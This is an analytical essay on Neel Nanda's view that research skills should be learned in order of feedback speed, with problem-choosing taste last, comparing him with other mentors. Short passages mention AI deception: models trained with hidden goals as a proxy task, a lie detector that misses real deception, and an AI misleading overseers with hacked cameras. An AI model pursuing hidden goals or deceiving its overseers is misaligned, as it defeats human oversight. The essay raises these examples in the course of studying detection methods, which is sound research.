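# Neel Nanda's claim that research skills are learned in order, with taste last

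## What Nanda claims and the order he recommends

Neel Nanda argues that people new to AI research should learn its skills in order of how soon they give feedback. He puts running experiments and reading the results first, rigor and clear writing later, and choosing good problems last.

Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Researchers in this field study how AI models work by examining their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and activations (the numbers it computes while handling a particular input). According to Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda*, he earlier worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah and created TransformerLens, a widely used software library for this kind of work. He is a former pure mathematician, has no PhD, and mentors through MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months.

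Nanda makes the claim in a sequence of posts and a later guide. He published the first post, *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), on 26 April 2025, and *My Research Process* (2025), on the mindsets a researcher needs, a day later. A third post, on research taste, followed around the start of May, and in it he promised a fourth on how to choose a research problem. By March 2026 the sequence still did not include that post, and its fourth entry was *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), dated 12 May. Choosing a problem, the skill he considers slowest to learn, therefore has no post of its own, although he did link to a draft of the whole sequence. The guide, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, posted on 2 September 2025, partly fills the gap and contains the fullest version of the learning order.

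### The four stages of a project

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda divides research into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation.

Ideation means choosing the problem. This can involve a long search across several areas, or almost no work if a mentor hands one over.

The only aim of exploration is to gain information. The researcher does not yet know the right questions, so she runs many quick experiments, plots the data in different ways and follows up whatever looks odd. At this stage she might ask what changes in a language model when developers train it to chat. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck here because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and feel bad that they don't.

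The understanding stage begins once the researcher has a hypothesis specific enough to write down and some idea of what evidence would count for or against it. Nanda's example is the hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the special marker that closes the user's turn. The researcher then tries to find out whether the hypothesis is true, mostly by looking for other explanations and testing them.

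Distillation means compressing the findings into a few claims, building a case for each that would persuade a skeptical outsider, and writing it up. Persuading an outsider is harder than convincing oneself, because the outsider has not seen all the small pieces of evidence gathered during the research.

Researchers move back and forth between these stages, and they often notice while writing up that an experiment is missing. Although ideation comes first in a project, Nanda wants beginners to learn it last and to start with the middle stages, exploration and understanding.

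### The skills, sorted by speed of feedback

The guide lists research skills grouped by feedback loop, the time from making a decision to learning whether it was good. Several entries include skills with longer feedback loops, which the right-hand column shows.

| Feedback takes | Skills | Slower skills inside them |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Planning and writing experiment code; running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result | Designing great experiments (days); knowing when rough code will do (days); checking that results support the conclusion (days); finding subtle bugs (days to weeks); spotting results that mislead (weeks) |
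| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results | Noticing one's own subtle confusions (weeks); knowing the literature deeply (weeks); making a write-up clear to readers, and showing them why it is interesting (weeks) |
| Weeks | Prioritizing the next experiment; deciding whether to continue or pivot; rejecting bad ideas without first doing a project on them | |
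| Months | Coming up with good research ideas | |

The right-hand column shows that a learner does not finish learning one skill before starting the next. In debugging, for example, a program that crashes gives feedback in seconds, but one that splits the text into the wrong units before passing it to the model will still run and produce slightly wrong numbers, perhaps for weeks. A person can be quick at fixing crashes and still be poor at finding these silent errors. Similarly, a beginner soon learns to read what a plot shows, but only much later learns to recognize what Nanda calls an interpretability illusion, a result that seems to reveal how the model works but does not.

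Rigor has no separate row because it appears almost entirely in the right-hand column, as the slow part of skills that a beginner starts learning in the first week. "Experiments first, rigor later" is a fair summary only if it means that rigor matures later, because Nanda wants beginners to be skeptical from their first small project onward. He tells them to treat every result as false until they have tried to disprove it.

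Nanda makes three claims with this list. The first is that people will get good at the fast skills sooner. He also generally advises learners to practice skills in the same order, following the feedback loops. Finally, he thinks the early skills help with the late ones, since experience of running and interpreting experiments gives "a much better base" for learning taste. This last claim is the mildest, because he never writes that people need that experience to learn to choose problems.

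### The learning plan

The guide turns the order of practice into a schedule with three steps.

The learner first spends at most a month on the basics. Nanda means a full working month, around 200 hours, and allows part-time learners longer. In that time she codes a simple transformer, the standard architecture of language models, from scratch. She also learns a few core techniques and at least one software library for looking inside models, skims the literature, and reads at least one paper carefully. Nanda warns against spending months on papers before writing any code. He expects the learner to move on without feeling ready and go back to fill gaps as projects expose them.

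The learner next spends two to four weeks on small throwaway projects of one to five days each, to practice exploration and understanding. (Elsewhere in the guide, Nanda gives three to four weeks as a good default.) If she goes two hours without learning anything, she should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends she can drop the problem. When a project ends, she spends at least an hour reviewing what worked and what she would do differently. She leaves ideation and distillation for later, and doesn't worry yet about whether the project is new or important.

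After that, the learner works toward full projects in sprints of one to two weeks. Each sprint ends with a review of an hour or two, after which the learner pivots unless the project looks truly promising. Sprints that are repeatedly extended become long projects. Nanda introduces ideation and distillation as skills to practice only at this stage. For ideation, he suggests setting aside an hour to write down at least twenty ideas and rate them, then ideally comparing the ratings with a mentor's.

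Taste comes last in Nanda's order, but learners start working on it fairly soon. A full-time learner who uses all the time allowed reaches the sprints after six to eight weeks and then starts deliberate practice at having ideas. Nanda expects mastery to take far longer. He suggests staying alert to chances to learn about taste throughout, including before the sprints, but treating it as a bonus.

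A beginner following this plan still needs a problem to work on. Nanda suggests that she "cheat" by borrowing someone else's judgment. She can take a problem from a mentor, pick one from a published list or research agenda, or make a small extension to an existing paper. This lets her put off the slowest skill and spend her time on those she can learn faster. He adds that searching for the best first project is a common mistake, since the first project will probably be badly chosen anyway.

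### What comes last is only part of taste

People often shorten Nanda's view to "taste comes last". By his own definition that is wrong.

Many researchers use "taste" narrowly. Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), defined it as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. Nanda uses it much more broadly, to mean the intuitions and judgment that guide every open-ended decision in a project, when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. These decisions include which problem to choose, whether to spend an afternoon on an anomaly, which experiment would separate two explanations, and which finding should be the main claim of the write-up. He prefers the broad sense because he thinks good judgment is a fairly general skill, so getting better at one of these decisions often helps with the rest.

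Within that broad sense, he separates tactical from strategic taste. Tactical taste covers things like designing a specific experiment or interpreting a single plot, where feedback takes minutes to days, so a beginner on a two-day project is already training it. Strategic taste covers the choice of a problem or a major direction, where feedback takes months or years. He expects tactical taste to improve much faster and tells readers not to blame themselves when strategic taste lags.

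The line between skills with fast and slow feedback is a little unclear. In the taste post, designing an experiment has a short feedback loop, while in the guide, deciding which experiment to do next takes weeks to learn from. These claims are consistent if designing an experiment is a different skill from choosing one. Researchers can usually tell that an experiment was badly designed when the results come back ambiguous, but they learn that a well-designed experiment was a poor use of the week only later, after it has led nowhere.

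The guide is also unclear about what "taste" means. Nanda calls coming up with good ideas the core of research taste and advises newcomers to "just ignore" taste for now. Under his broad definition, they would have to ignore their judgment about experiments and results, which he wants them to practice in the small projects. The advice makes sense only if "taste" here means the narrow, strategic kind.

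Even within strategic taste, some parts take longer to learn than others. Nanda breaks taste down into gut intuition, a conceptual framework, a picture of what matters in the field, and conviction. He thinks a learner can pick up the framework and the picture fairly directly, by reading and talking to experts, but intuition takes years of examples. Novices often feel conviction about a direction well before they can recognize a bad one.

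### Where writing belongs

Nanda doesn't give writing a consistent place in the order. In the taste post, he lists "clearly communicating simple results" among the skills to master first, alongside coding and running experiments. In the guide, he groups writing up results with the skills that get feedback within days, which would place it fairly early. But he then leaves write-ups out of the small projects and takes them up seriously only in the sprints.

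The likeliest way to reconcile these claims is that they concern different kinds of writing. Explaining one plot to a colleague takes little time, and a beginner will soon make instructive mistakes. A paper needs a case that withstands skeptics, a sense of what strangers will find confusing, and a result worth reporting, which someone on her third two-day project rarely has. Still, Nanda observes that people often don't understand their own project until they write it up. That is a reason to write early, even if nobody else reads the result, but the schedule in the guide makes little use of it. One commenter on his second post put writing earlier still, describing becoming passable at distillation first, then understanding, then exploration, and finally ideation. This is one person's experience, but it agrees with Nanda about what comes last and disagrees about nearly everything before it.

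### An example: repeating a truth-probe experiment

One starter project in the guide is to repeat the truth-probe experiments from the paper *Geometry of Truth* on a newer model and see how well the probes work in other settings. Nanda does not say when someone doing this project would learn each lesson, but his categories fit it easily.

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. Suppose a beginner collects short factual statements, half true and half false. She feeds each one to the model and records the activations at one layer as a vector x. She then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, and tests the probe on statements she held back.

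On day one she learns whether her code runs and whether the probe beats the 50% she would get by guessing. If the probe doesn't, she can try another layer and see the result in minutes. But she may not notice that she gave the model text in the wrong format. Nanda warns that this mistake can lower performance only slightly while corrupting the results. A probe that should have scored 95% might score 85%, and she could easily mistake the gap for a discovery about the newer model.

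During the first week she tries the probe on other topics and on negated sentences such as "Paris is not in France". If accuracy drops sharply, the probe was probably detecting something that correlated with truth in her original statements, and she read too much into the day-one result. She also shows a friend a page of notes and learns which paragraph made no sense. Then she has to decide whether to spend another week on negation or drop the project, and she won't know for a few more weeks whether she decided well.

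After three months she may have some idea whether the question was worth asking, that is, whether other researchers learned anything from the answer or it led to a better experiment. But because she borrowed the question, she learns little from the outcome about her own ability to choose problems, unless the extension was her idea or she wrote down in advance how she expected things to go. Borrowing a question lets her practice the fast skills immediately but gives her very little practice at the slow one.

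### Nanda's caveats

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda writes that his is not the definitive way to do research, that his own experience colors it heavily and that it may not apply to the reader. In the guide he adds that there is no single correct way to learn research. When he calls something a mistake, he means that he often sees people do it and thinks it serves them badly.

He also wrote for people entering mechanistic interpretability, which he considers unusually easy to learn alone because experiments are quick and need little computing power. He hopes the framework is useful in any empirical science with short feedback loops, "and possibly even beyond that". His evidence comes from supervising more than twenty papers by April 2025, and he does not compare the researchers he supervised with people who learned the same skills in a different order.

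## Why feedback speed would put taste last

Nanda's case for putting taste last rests on how people learn from experience. He never sets it out formally, but it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People improve at a skill by making decisions and finding out how they turned out.
2. The shorter the feedback loop, the more of these results a learner gets in a given time.
3. Of all research skills, choosing problems has the longest loop, at months and sometimes years.
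4. So people improve most slowly at choosing problems, and get good at it last.

Chris Olah had made the same point four years earlier in *Research Taste Exercises*. He wrote that a real test of a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on her taste each year. He called the piece a rough note and himself "hardly an expert".

Psychologists who study expertise broadly accept the first premise, but only for predictable tasks. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people become experts through experience only if it gives them immediate, accurate feedback, which unpredictable tasks can't provide. Nanda discusses the speed of feedback but says little about predictability.

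### Taste as a network in training

Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network. A network starts with random weights and gives useless answers. Training adjusts the weights a little after each example to reduce the error, and after enough varied examples the network also does well on new cases. A new researcher's intuition starts out just as unreliable, and her training examples are research decisions whose outcomes she has seen. She may collect dozens a day while debugging, but only a few a year when choosing problems.

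Nanda also uses the analogy to sort the sources of data. Doing one's own research is like slow reinforcement learning, where a system gets its reward long after it acts. A mentor's answer is like a labeled example, which gives the right response immediately. Published papers are a large ready-made dataset, but they are biased because failed projects rarely get published.

Of Nanda's four parts of taste, the analogy fits only intuition well. Intuition is the quick sense that a result matters or that a direction is a rabbit hole. The conceptual framework is explicit knowledge, which in interpretability includes how transformers work and what each technique can reveal. A researcher uses it to explain or overrule her gut feeling. The strategic picture covers which problems matter, what people have tried and what would count as new. Nanda builds his own by asking what would make advanced AI safer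 and working back to steps he can take now. Slow feedback matters less for the framework and the strategic picture, because a learner doesn't have to work them out from her own results.

The fourth part, conviction, instead comes too early, before good judgment. It helps researchers get through setbacks, but Nanda often mentors people who start out too attached to flawed ideas and respond badly to criticism. He finds that watching a few exciting ideas fail tends to help them. He advises researchers to write down why an idea looks promising and what they expect to happen, then pursue it and compare the results with what they wrote. He wants them to work confidently from day to day but regularly step back and ask whether to drop the project.

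### How much data a slow loop costs

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose a learner works for 1,000 hours, or about six months full-time. She would get 500 results on a skill with a two-hour feedback loop, but only about two on a skill with a three-month loop, which is about 520 working hours.

Now suppose she wants to know how often her decisions are good. If the true success rate is p and she has n independent results, her estimate will typically be off by about its standard error, √(p(1−p)/n). With p at 50%, that is 2.2 percentage points after 500 results and 35 points after two. Half the time, her two projects will both succeed or both fail, so her estimate will be 100% or 0%. Reducing the standard error to 10 points would take 25 projects, or more than six years if she did them one at a time.

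The gap in learning is smaller than the gap in results, because the error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of results. With 250 times as many results, the estimate is only about 16 times more precise.

The illustration also treats each project as a single success or failure. Nanda points out that a project contains much more information than that, and a careful review can help separate a bad choice of problem from poor execution or bad luck.

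The number of results a person sees also depends on how many projects they follow at once. For early 2026, Nanda planned to supervise about eight MATS scholars working in pairs, so he would see four outcomes in the twelve weeks it took each scholar to see one. Mentor and scholar wait equally long for each result, so part of a mentor's advantage in taste may come from seeing more of them.

### Ways to shorten the wait

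Olah's exercises give a learner faster but less reliable feedback on her ideas than carrying them out would. In the first, she lists research ideas, asks a mentor she respects to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones they disagree on. In another, she watches for other people trying ideas she has had. If she brainstorms regularly, she may have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries, so other researchers will test some of them for her. Olah expects this kind of feedback to be worse than the feedback from doing the project oneself, but orders of magnitude more plentiful.

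Nanda, who credits Olah, also has the learner predict the answer before she sees it. Before a meeting, she writes down her questions and what she expects the mentor to say. Where she is wrong, she asks what the mentor knew or noticed that she didn't, then repeats the reasoning in her own words until the mentor agrees that she has understood it. With a paper, she reads the introduction and guesses the methods and main results before reading on. In project reviews, she compares what she expected from her earlier decisions with what happened.

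L Rudolf L, who interviewed Nanda and other researchers about research skill, estimates that a mentor can give feedback about 7,000 times faster than a large machine learning experiment. The experiment might take a month, while a mentor can comment in detail on ten ideas in an hour. His estimate counts all 720 hours in a month. Counting only working hours, about 170, reduces the speedup to roughly 1,700 times. Both figures compare only speed, and L Rudolf L accepts that a mentor's opinion is worth less than an actual result.

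A learner who trains on a mentor's ratings also learns the mentor's errors, which limits how much the ratings help. Suppose, again as an illustration, that half of all projects of a certain kind would succeed, but her mentor is too pessimistic and approves only 30% of them. After 500 ratings she will put the success rate at about 30%, with a standard error of 2 points, so her estimate will be about 20 points too low. That is still better than relying on two projects of her own, where the typical error is 35 points. Her own record becomes the better guide only at about the seventh project, nearly two years in. On these numbers, a beginner should rely on even a biased mentor, and a researcher with several projects behind her should start checking the mentor's ratings against actual results.

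Olah printed replies from two researchers who were more hostile to mentors. Christian Szegedy said that most of his research mistakes came from listening to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas everyone dismissed. Sergey Gorbunov told graduate students not to listen to their advisers at all. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warned of survivorship bias, since we are less likely to hear from people who ignored good advice and failed. His safeguard is to ask where one's whole research community has shown poor taste in recent years, and to state the best case for a rival school.

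### Lending taste

A mentor can also make the learner's lack of taste matter less. Nanda tells applicants to his MATS stream that taste takes a long time to gain but very little time to use, so his main job is to supply it while they develop their own. He meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over twelve weeks. In that time the pair works roughly 960 hours, if both work 40-hour weeks. He spends the meetings on decisions such as which problem to choose, when to abandon a direction and what else could explain a result.

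A researcher who takes a problem from a mentor can still get some practice at choosing one by first spending a few minutes predicting what the mentor will choose.

### Whether problem choice can be learned at all

Nanda's argument assumes that people draw the right lesson from results once they arrive. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when that is true. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of expert intuition, and Daniel Kahneman its failures, but they agreed on two conditions for it to become reliable. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can notice and what happens next. The person must also have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

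Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection in an infant before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. People who forecast political events many years ahead do not meet the first condition. In Philip Tetlock's long study, experts made such forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Faster feedback would not help them much, because the problem is the task itself.

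Choosing research problems clearly lacks rapid, unequivocal feedback. Whether it has valid cues is less clear. Kahneman and Klein say that skill at poker grows with play, even though good bets often lose. If choosing problems is like poker, researchers can learn it slowly, as Nanda expects. If it is closer to long-range political forecasting, researchers never learn taste, rather than learning it last, and senior researchers only believe they have it.

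Nanda thinks taste can be learned. He reports that his own intuitive recommendations have "a decent hit rate" and that experienced researchers are often fantastic at this, but he gives no figures. Confidence is poor evidence of good judgment here. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt certain. Nanda warns of the same problem in novices who form convictions early, and Kahneman and Klein give reason to think that experienced people have it too.

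Even fast feedback can teach the wrong thing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early 20th-century doctor in New York who diagnosed typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. He was always right, because he was spreading the disease with his hands. The paper calls a learning environment kind when the cases a person learns from match those she must later judge, and wicked when the two differ systematically, in which case seeing more cases may not help.

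Research has several wicked features, including the bias toward successful papers. Another is the "hot stove" effect that Hogarth and colleagues list, in which people avoid whatever went badly the first time and so never discover that they were just unlucky. A student whose first open-ended project fails may then stick to safe extensions of other people's papers. A mentor might also give more time to the ideas he likes, which would help them succeed and make his judgment seem right. A researcher therefore gets few results from the slow loop, and some of them will mislead her.

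### How Nanda's own team waited for feedback

Nanda's team ran into both problems with sparse autoencoders, a technique it spent much of 2024 on. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers hoped each feature would stand for something a person could recognize, which would have made much of interpretability easier.

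They had quick feedback throughout. They could measure how accurately the features rebuilt the original activations, and they found designs that scored better. But nobody knew whether a better score meant the technique would help anyone understand models, which was what they cared about. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said of the first half of 2024, "I honestly don't think I learned that much".

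The team learned more once they tried to use the technique. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether it helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes, simple classifiers like the truth probe, did better, and partly for this reason the team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, reported that the technique at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple methods achieved similar results. In a post about that work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admitted that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" until they looked hard for a strong baseline.

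The work partly succeeded, because sparse autoencoders turned out to be good at finding things nobody was looking for. Still, an expert team that could run quick experiments needed many months to learn whether a major research direction was worth pursuing. That delay supports Nanda's third premise and suggests that experience alone does little to shorten the feedback loop. The case also complicates his second premise, because the team got many fast results that were barely relevant to the strategic question.

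*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published the day before the talk, recommends getting faster feedback by grounding projects in proxy tasks. These are objective tests that researchers can run on today's models and that track a longer-term goal. For example, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and a second group tries to discover it. Success would be some evidence that the second group's methods could expose hidden goals in future systems. The team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and advises extending a period of open exploration no more than once.

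Proxy tasks can mislead as well. The DeepMind team's example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly states that it is about to lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark of such statements but miss real deception. The team also describes how Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. One of the group's projects spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before it produced anything testable, and it might have produced nothing if it had used a proxy task from the start. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because it has early access to new models and excellent taste. On that view, beginners need short feedback loops more than experts do.

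### From an order of mastery to an order of practice

At most, the four steps predict the order in which people will get good at research skills. They don't show that people should practice the skills in that order. One could even argue that people should start earliest on the skill with the slowest feedback. If a learner writes down in her first week which of ten new projects in her field will work out, she may begin to find out in her fourth month whether she was right. The exercise takes an hour, so it leaves plenty of time for learning to code.

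To get from the order in which skills are mastered to the order in which to practise them, Nanda needs the further premise that later skills build on earlier ones. He clearly believes this. In the comments on *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, a beginner asked how to tell, before running any experiments, whether a question would break new ground. Nanda replied that this was a matter of taste, and recommended not caring about it at first and learning "how to do anything at all".

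The best support for the premise is that a failed project teaches little about the idea behind it if the researcher lacked the skill to test it properly. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being good, and bad ideas always fail. A beginner can make a good idea work 30% of the time, and a skilled researcher 90%. After a failed project, the chance that the idea was good drops from 50% to 41% for the beginner and to 9% for the skilled researcher. Strategic feedback is scarce, and learning to run experiments first makes each piece of it more informative.

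Nanda also relies on transfer, since he expects practice on small decisions to improve the large ones. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team similarly advises researchers to switch to focused projects if their open-ended explorations keep failing, because the skills they build on those projects will help them explore better later. But Kahneman and Klein found that expertise is usually patchy. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. In the same way, a researcher could be very good at reading plots but keep choosing problems that don't matter.

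Nanda's argument also requires that practice on small decisions improve problem choice moderately. If it helped a great deal, a learner would not have to wait for slow results and taste would not lag so far behind, but small decisions would be poor preparation for choosing problems if it helped very little. Nanda offers no evidence of how much the practice transfers.

The argument from failed projects doesn't depend on transfer, but it applies only to what a learner gets from her own projects. She can also practice judging ideas by predicting a mentor's ratings or guessing a paper's results, which takes some background knowledge but very little coding skill. The argument therefore gives her good reason to put off ambitious projects of her own, but little reason to put off all practice at judging ideas. L Rudolf L agrees that taste takes longest to develop and concludes that it is the most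 important thing for a researcher to work on.

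## Where other mentors agree and disagree

Other researchers who train newcomers have written about the same question, most of them before Nanda set out his order in 2025. None was responding to him, and all but L Rudolf L, who had interviewed him, seem to have reached their views independently. The direct replies come from readers who commented on Nanda's guide.

### Starting with hands-on work

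These mentors agree most that people should start research before they can choose problems well. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah warns against trying to find the perfect problem or have a brilliant insight before doing hands-on work. He thinks taste needs both theoretical knowledge and close familiarity with the work. One of his suggestions is to help with someone else's project, which teaches a lot without the stress of leading it or a long commitment to the topic.

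Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, made a similar case in January 2023. He urged newcomers to machine learning to "touch reality" early by running an experiment or proving a theorem that could show their idea was wrong. He had learned this on a project that used Bayesian neural networks, which estimate their own uncertainty, to decide what to ask people in order to learn their values. Chan trusted these networks because well-known professors had recently published impressive results with them. After several months the project had produced nothing. An engineer later found that many of the algorithms, including the one Chan's project used, often failed on simple four-dimensional test cases. Chan thinks trying a few toy problems at the start would have saved him much of the effort. Checking a method on an easy example is a fast skill, and here it would have exposed a bad strategic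 choice.

One commenter on Chan's post, who knew interpretability and pure mathematics, thought the best reason to start early was that it leads to better ideas, because a researcher who has worked with the material has more unresolved questions to be curious about. This matches Nanda's premise that early skills help develop later ones, though it is again one person's impression.

Chan also cites the alignment researcher John Wentworth's point that newcomers think ideas are scarcer than they are and so cling to their first one. L Rudolf L reports becoming much more willing to discard ideas after working through a few. If ideas are plentiful, a badly chosen first project does little harm, as Nanda says.

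Scott Emmons objected that quick tests can be too easy. In deep learning, methods that work on toy examples often fail on real tasks, so he advised spending almost no time on toy experiments when testing a new method. Chan added a note agreeing that toy results are not enough. The quickest feedback may therefore mislead even someone practicing only the fast skills.

By December 2024, Chan no longer actively recommended his own post. He wrote it for newcomers who had read a few papers and were trying to combine several recent ideas into an ambitious project. Since then, AI safety had become much more empirical, and others had published the same advice. Chan also described the opposite mistake, common in academia and industry, of running experiments without forming a detailed picture of why things work. People who make that mistake would gain less from advice to experiment first.

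Oliver Sourbut makes a more theoretical argument in *You can't skip exploration* (2025), an essay on how AI could change research. He describes taste as a learned sense of which experiments will be most informative. He argues that even the world's best reasoner, with all existing knowledge, would have to experiment to discover anything new. He thinks some habits, such as open-mindedness, carry over between fields, but people master taste in a field only through experience of it. This doesn't show that choosing problems must come last, because he is mostly discussing the choice of experiments, which Nanda would call tactical taste. Sourbut adds that taste loses value as a field moves on, and very quickly in AI. This is a reason not to spend years refining one's judgment of problems before being able to act on it.

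Ethan Perez supervises alignment projects at Anthropic and outside it. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), he says that 70% of what he looks for in a collaborator is getting ideas to work quickly, 20% is driving the project's direction, and 5% is clear communication, with the rest for things like being a good teammate. For people on their first project he leans further toward execution, because he often sets the direction himself. His list explicitly leaves out interpretability, so it offers some support for Nanda's priorities from outside his field. But Perez admits that he was still bad at implementing things quickly about six months into doing research, which suggests that even skills with fast feedback can take a while to learn.

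### Whether to start with the slowest skill

Nanda tells beginners to set taste aside, but L Rudolf L puts it first because he thinks it explains most of the gap between junior and senior researchers.

To show how much taste matters, L Rudolf L imagines a proof that takes four steps. Someone who picks the right move 80% of the time will complete it on 41% of attempts (0.8⁴), about three times as often as someone who picks it 60% of the time (0.6⁴, or 13%). He saw something similar during his master's degree, when he was stuck on some mathematics. An hour with a PhD student got him further than several hours alone, and a professor then took fifteen minutes to find an approach that worked.

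Both examples are about choosing the next step on a problem someone has already chosen, so they are a better argument for tactical taste than for starting early on strategic taste.

L Rudolf L and Nanda were also answering different questions. L Rudolf L asked what a bright, technical person who was learning fast would get wrong without noticing, or be unable to fix quickly. That largely excludes skills with fast feedback, because such a person would soon notice and fix their mistakes. Nanda is advising people who may never have run an experiment on a model. A complete beginner could reasonably follow Nanda's advice, and a good programmer with some research experience could reasonably follow L Rudolf L's.

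In *How to do research*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman also puts the ability to choose the right problems ahead of raw technical skill. This seems to conflict with the 20% that Perez gives to direction, but Perez is describing people whose supervisor can provide much of that direction. Problem choice can matter most to a project's outcome and still be a small part of a junior researcher's job.

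Perez's way of choosing projects suggests that fast skills can partly replace taste. In *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), interviewer Henry Sleight suggested that Perez could choose by trying things out only because he had good intuitions about alignment. Perez replied that his intuitions weren't particularly strong. He often takes a topic that other people consider important and just starts on it. He may be underrating himself, and he still relies on the field's judgment of what matters. But if he is right, a researcher who can test ideas quickly needs less skill at predicting which will work.

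Teachers can introduce problem selection alongside experimental skills. MAIA, an AI safety student group at MIT, spends one week of its course on both how to judge whether a problem is important, neglected and tractable, and on exploration, hypothesis testing and fast experiments. Its readings include work by Schulman, Perez and Nanda. Discussing how to judge problems takes little time away from learning to experiment, but it is much less than the practice L Rudolf L has in mind.

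L Rudolf L also differs from Nanda on rigor. Several people told him that junior researchers read too much into their evidence, but that many stop doing this after one round of peer review and some never do it. He nearly left rigor off his list of hard skills, but kept it partly because of confirmation bias and partly because Wentworth argues that researchers are often not measuring what they think they are. He warns that the work can require more suspicion than people expect, even after they have been told to expect a lot. That warning fits Nanda's view that beginners start learning rigor early and master it late.

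### Copying a mentor's taste

Nanda's plan leans on mentors. Szegedy and Gorbunov, whose warnings against listening to mentors Olah published, had separate reasons for them.

Szegedy thought a research idea had to be either ahead of everyone else's or contrary to conventional wisdom, and that the second kind took "less skill, but more courage". If so, beginners have the most to gain from ignoring their mentors, because they lack skill. Olah raised survivorship bias in his reply, and also said that people reach scientific maturity at different times. He suspected that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, and that others would thrive. His answer supports borrowing a problem by default, except for people who already have strong ideas and can test them.

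Gorbunov's reason was that graduate school is the only time when people can fail as often as they need to, while established researchers have agendas of their own. He admitted that his advice could be used to argue against itself. Nanda also sees value in failure, but he prefers people to fail in a project of a few days, so that they lose far less time than a year of a PhD.

Nanda concedes in the guide that many mentors are not great researchers, and that they may have bad taste or taste poorly suited to interpretability. He leaves it to the reader to decide what to do about this, which is a gap in his plan, because someone who needs to borrow taste can't easily tell who has it. Olah's suggestion of interviewing several researchers about how they pick problems would help a little, since the learner could at least see where they disagree. L Rudolf L had often heard that people rarely do great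 work without having been mentored by a great researcher, but he doubted that anyone had good statistics on this.

Perez is more enthusiastic about close mentorship, calling it possibly the fastest way to become an expert. He says the main thing is to build a strong mental model of what the mentor would say, but he sees this as a way to become good enough to improve on the mentor. His best collaborators propose better next steps than his own and try good ideas he hadn't thought of.

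Compromising with an advisor may be worse than either copying them or working independently. Olah sometimes meets PhD students who bend their interests into something their advisor will accept. He thinks they end up with ideas chosen for compromise rather than quality, and lose a chance to build taste. He recommends that they either move to a group that shares their interests or adopt their current group's interests for a while and try to show good taste within them. The second option is close to what Nanda asks of beginners.

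### Research without quick experiments

Theory lies outside the fast empirical work that Nanda wrote for, but it may be less of an exception to his order than it looks. Mark Xu, who worked on alignment theory with Paul Christiano, thinks people misunderstand it. In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022), he says that theorists, like empirical researchers, explore, form hypotheses and try to refute them, rather than sitting in a room until a brilliant insight arrives. They test their hypotheses on thought experiments, toy examples and calculations.

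His examples come from a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when its overseers are looking at faked evidence. Suppose two cameras watch a diamond. Each shows a diamond if the diamond is there (d) or if someone has hacked that camera (h₁ or h₂):

- camera 1 = d OR h₁
- camera 2 = d OR h₂

An obvious rule is to report a diamond whenever both cameras show one. It fails if a thief hacks both cameras and takes the diamond. If a single hack controls both cameras, each camera shows a diamond when d OR h is true, where d means the diamond is there and h means the cameras are hacked. Swapping d and h leaves this formula unchanged, so no rule that uses only the formula can tell a real diamond from a hack. Xu would then ask what structure the toy model is missing. A theorist can work through this in an afternoon and learn that a proposed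 solution is wrong.

Xu deliberately keeps his feedback loops short. He usually spends a day or two on one part of the process, such as proposing an algorithm or looking for counterexamples, and would start to worry after about three days on a single part. He also expects to have concrete progress to show every few days or weeks. He accepts that theory is harder than empirical work because good feedback from the real world is scarce. He can use counterexamples to check whether a solution works, but not whether the problem was worth solving. So Nanda's order applies to theory better than one might expect, since theorists can also learn the skills with fast feedback first, and taste in problems is still the slow one to learn.

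A commenter objected that Xu's advice would have ruled out some of the best science. Charles Darwin spent five years traveling on the *Beagle* without a fixed goal. After realizing that species change, he spent about a year and a half working out why, with little visible progress for much of that time. Michael Faraday did many of his experiments on electricity because they seemed fun. The commenter acknowledged that Xu had limited his advice to one kind of research, but feared that readers would forget this.

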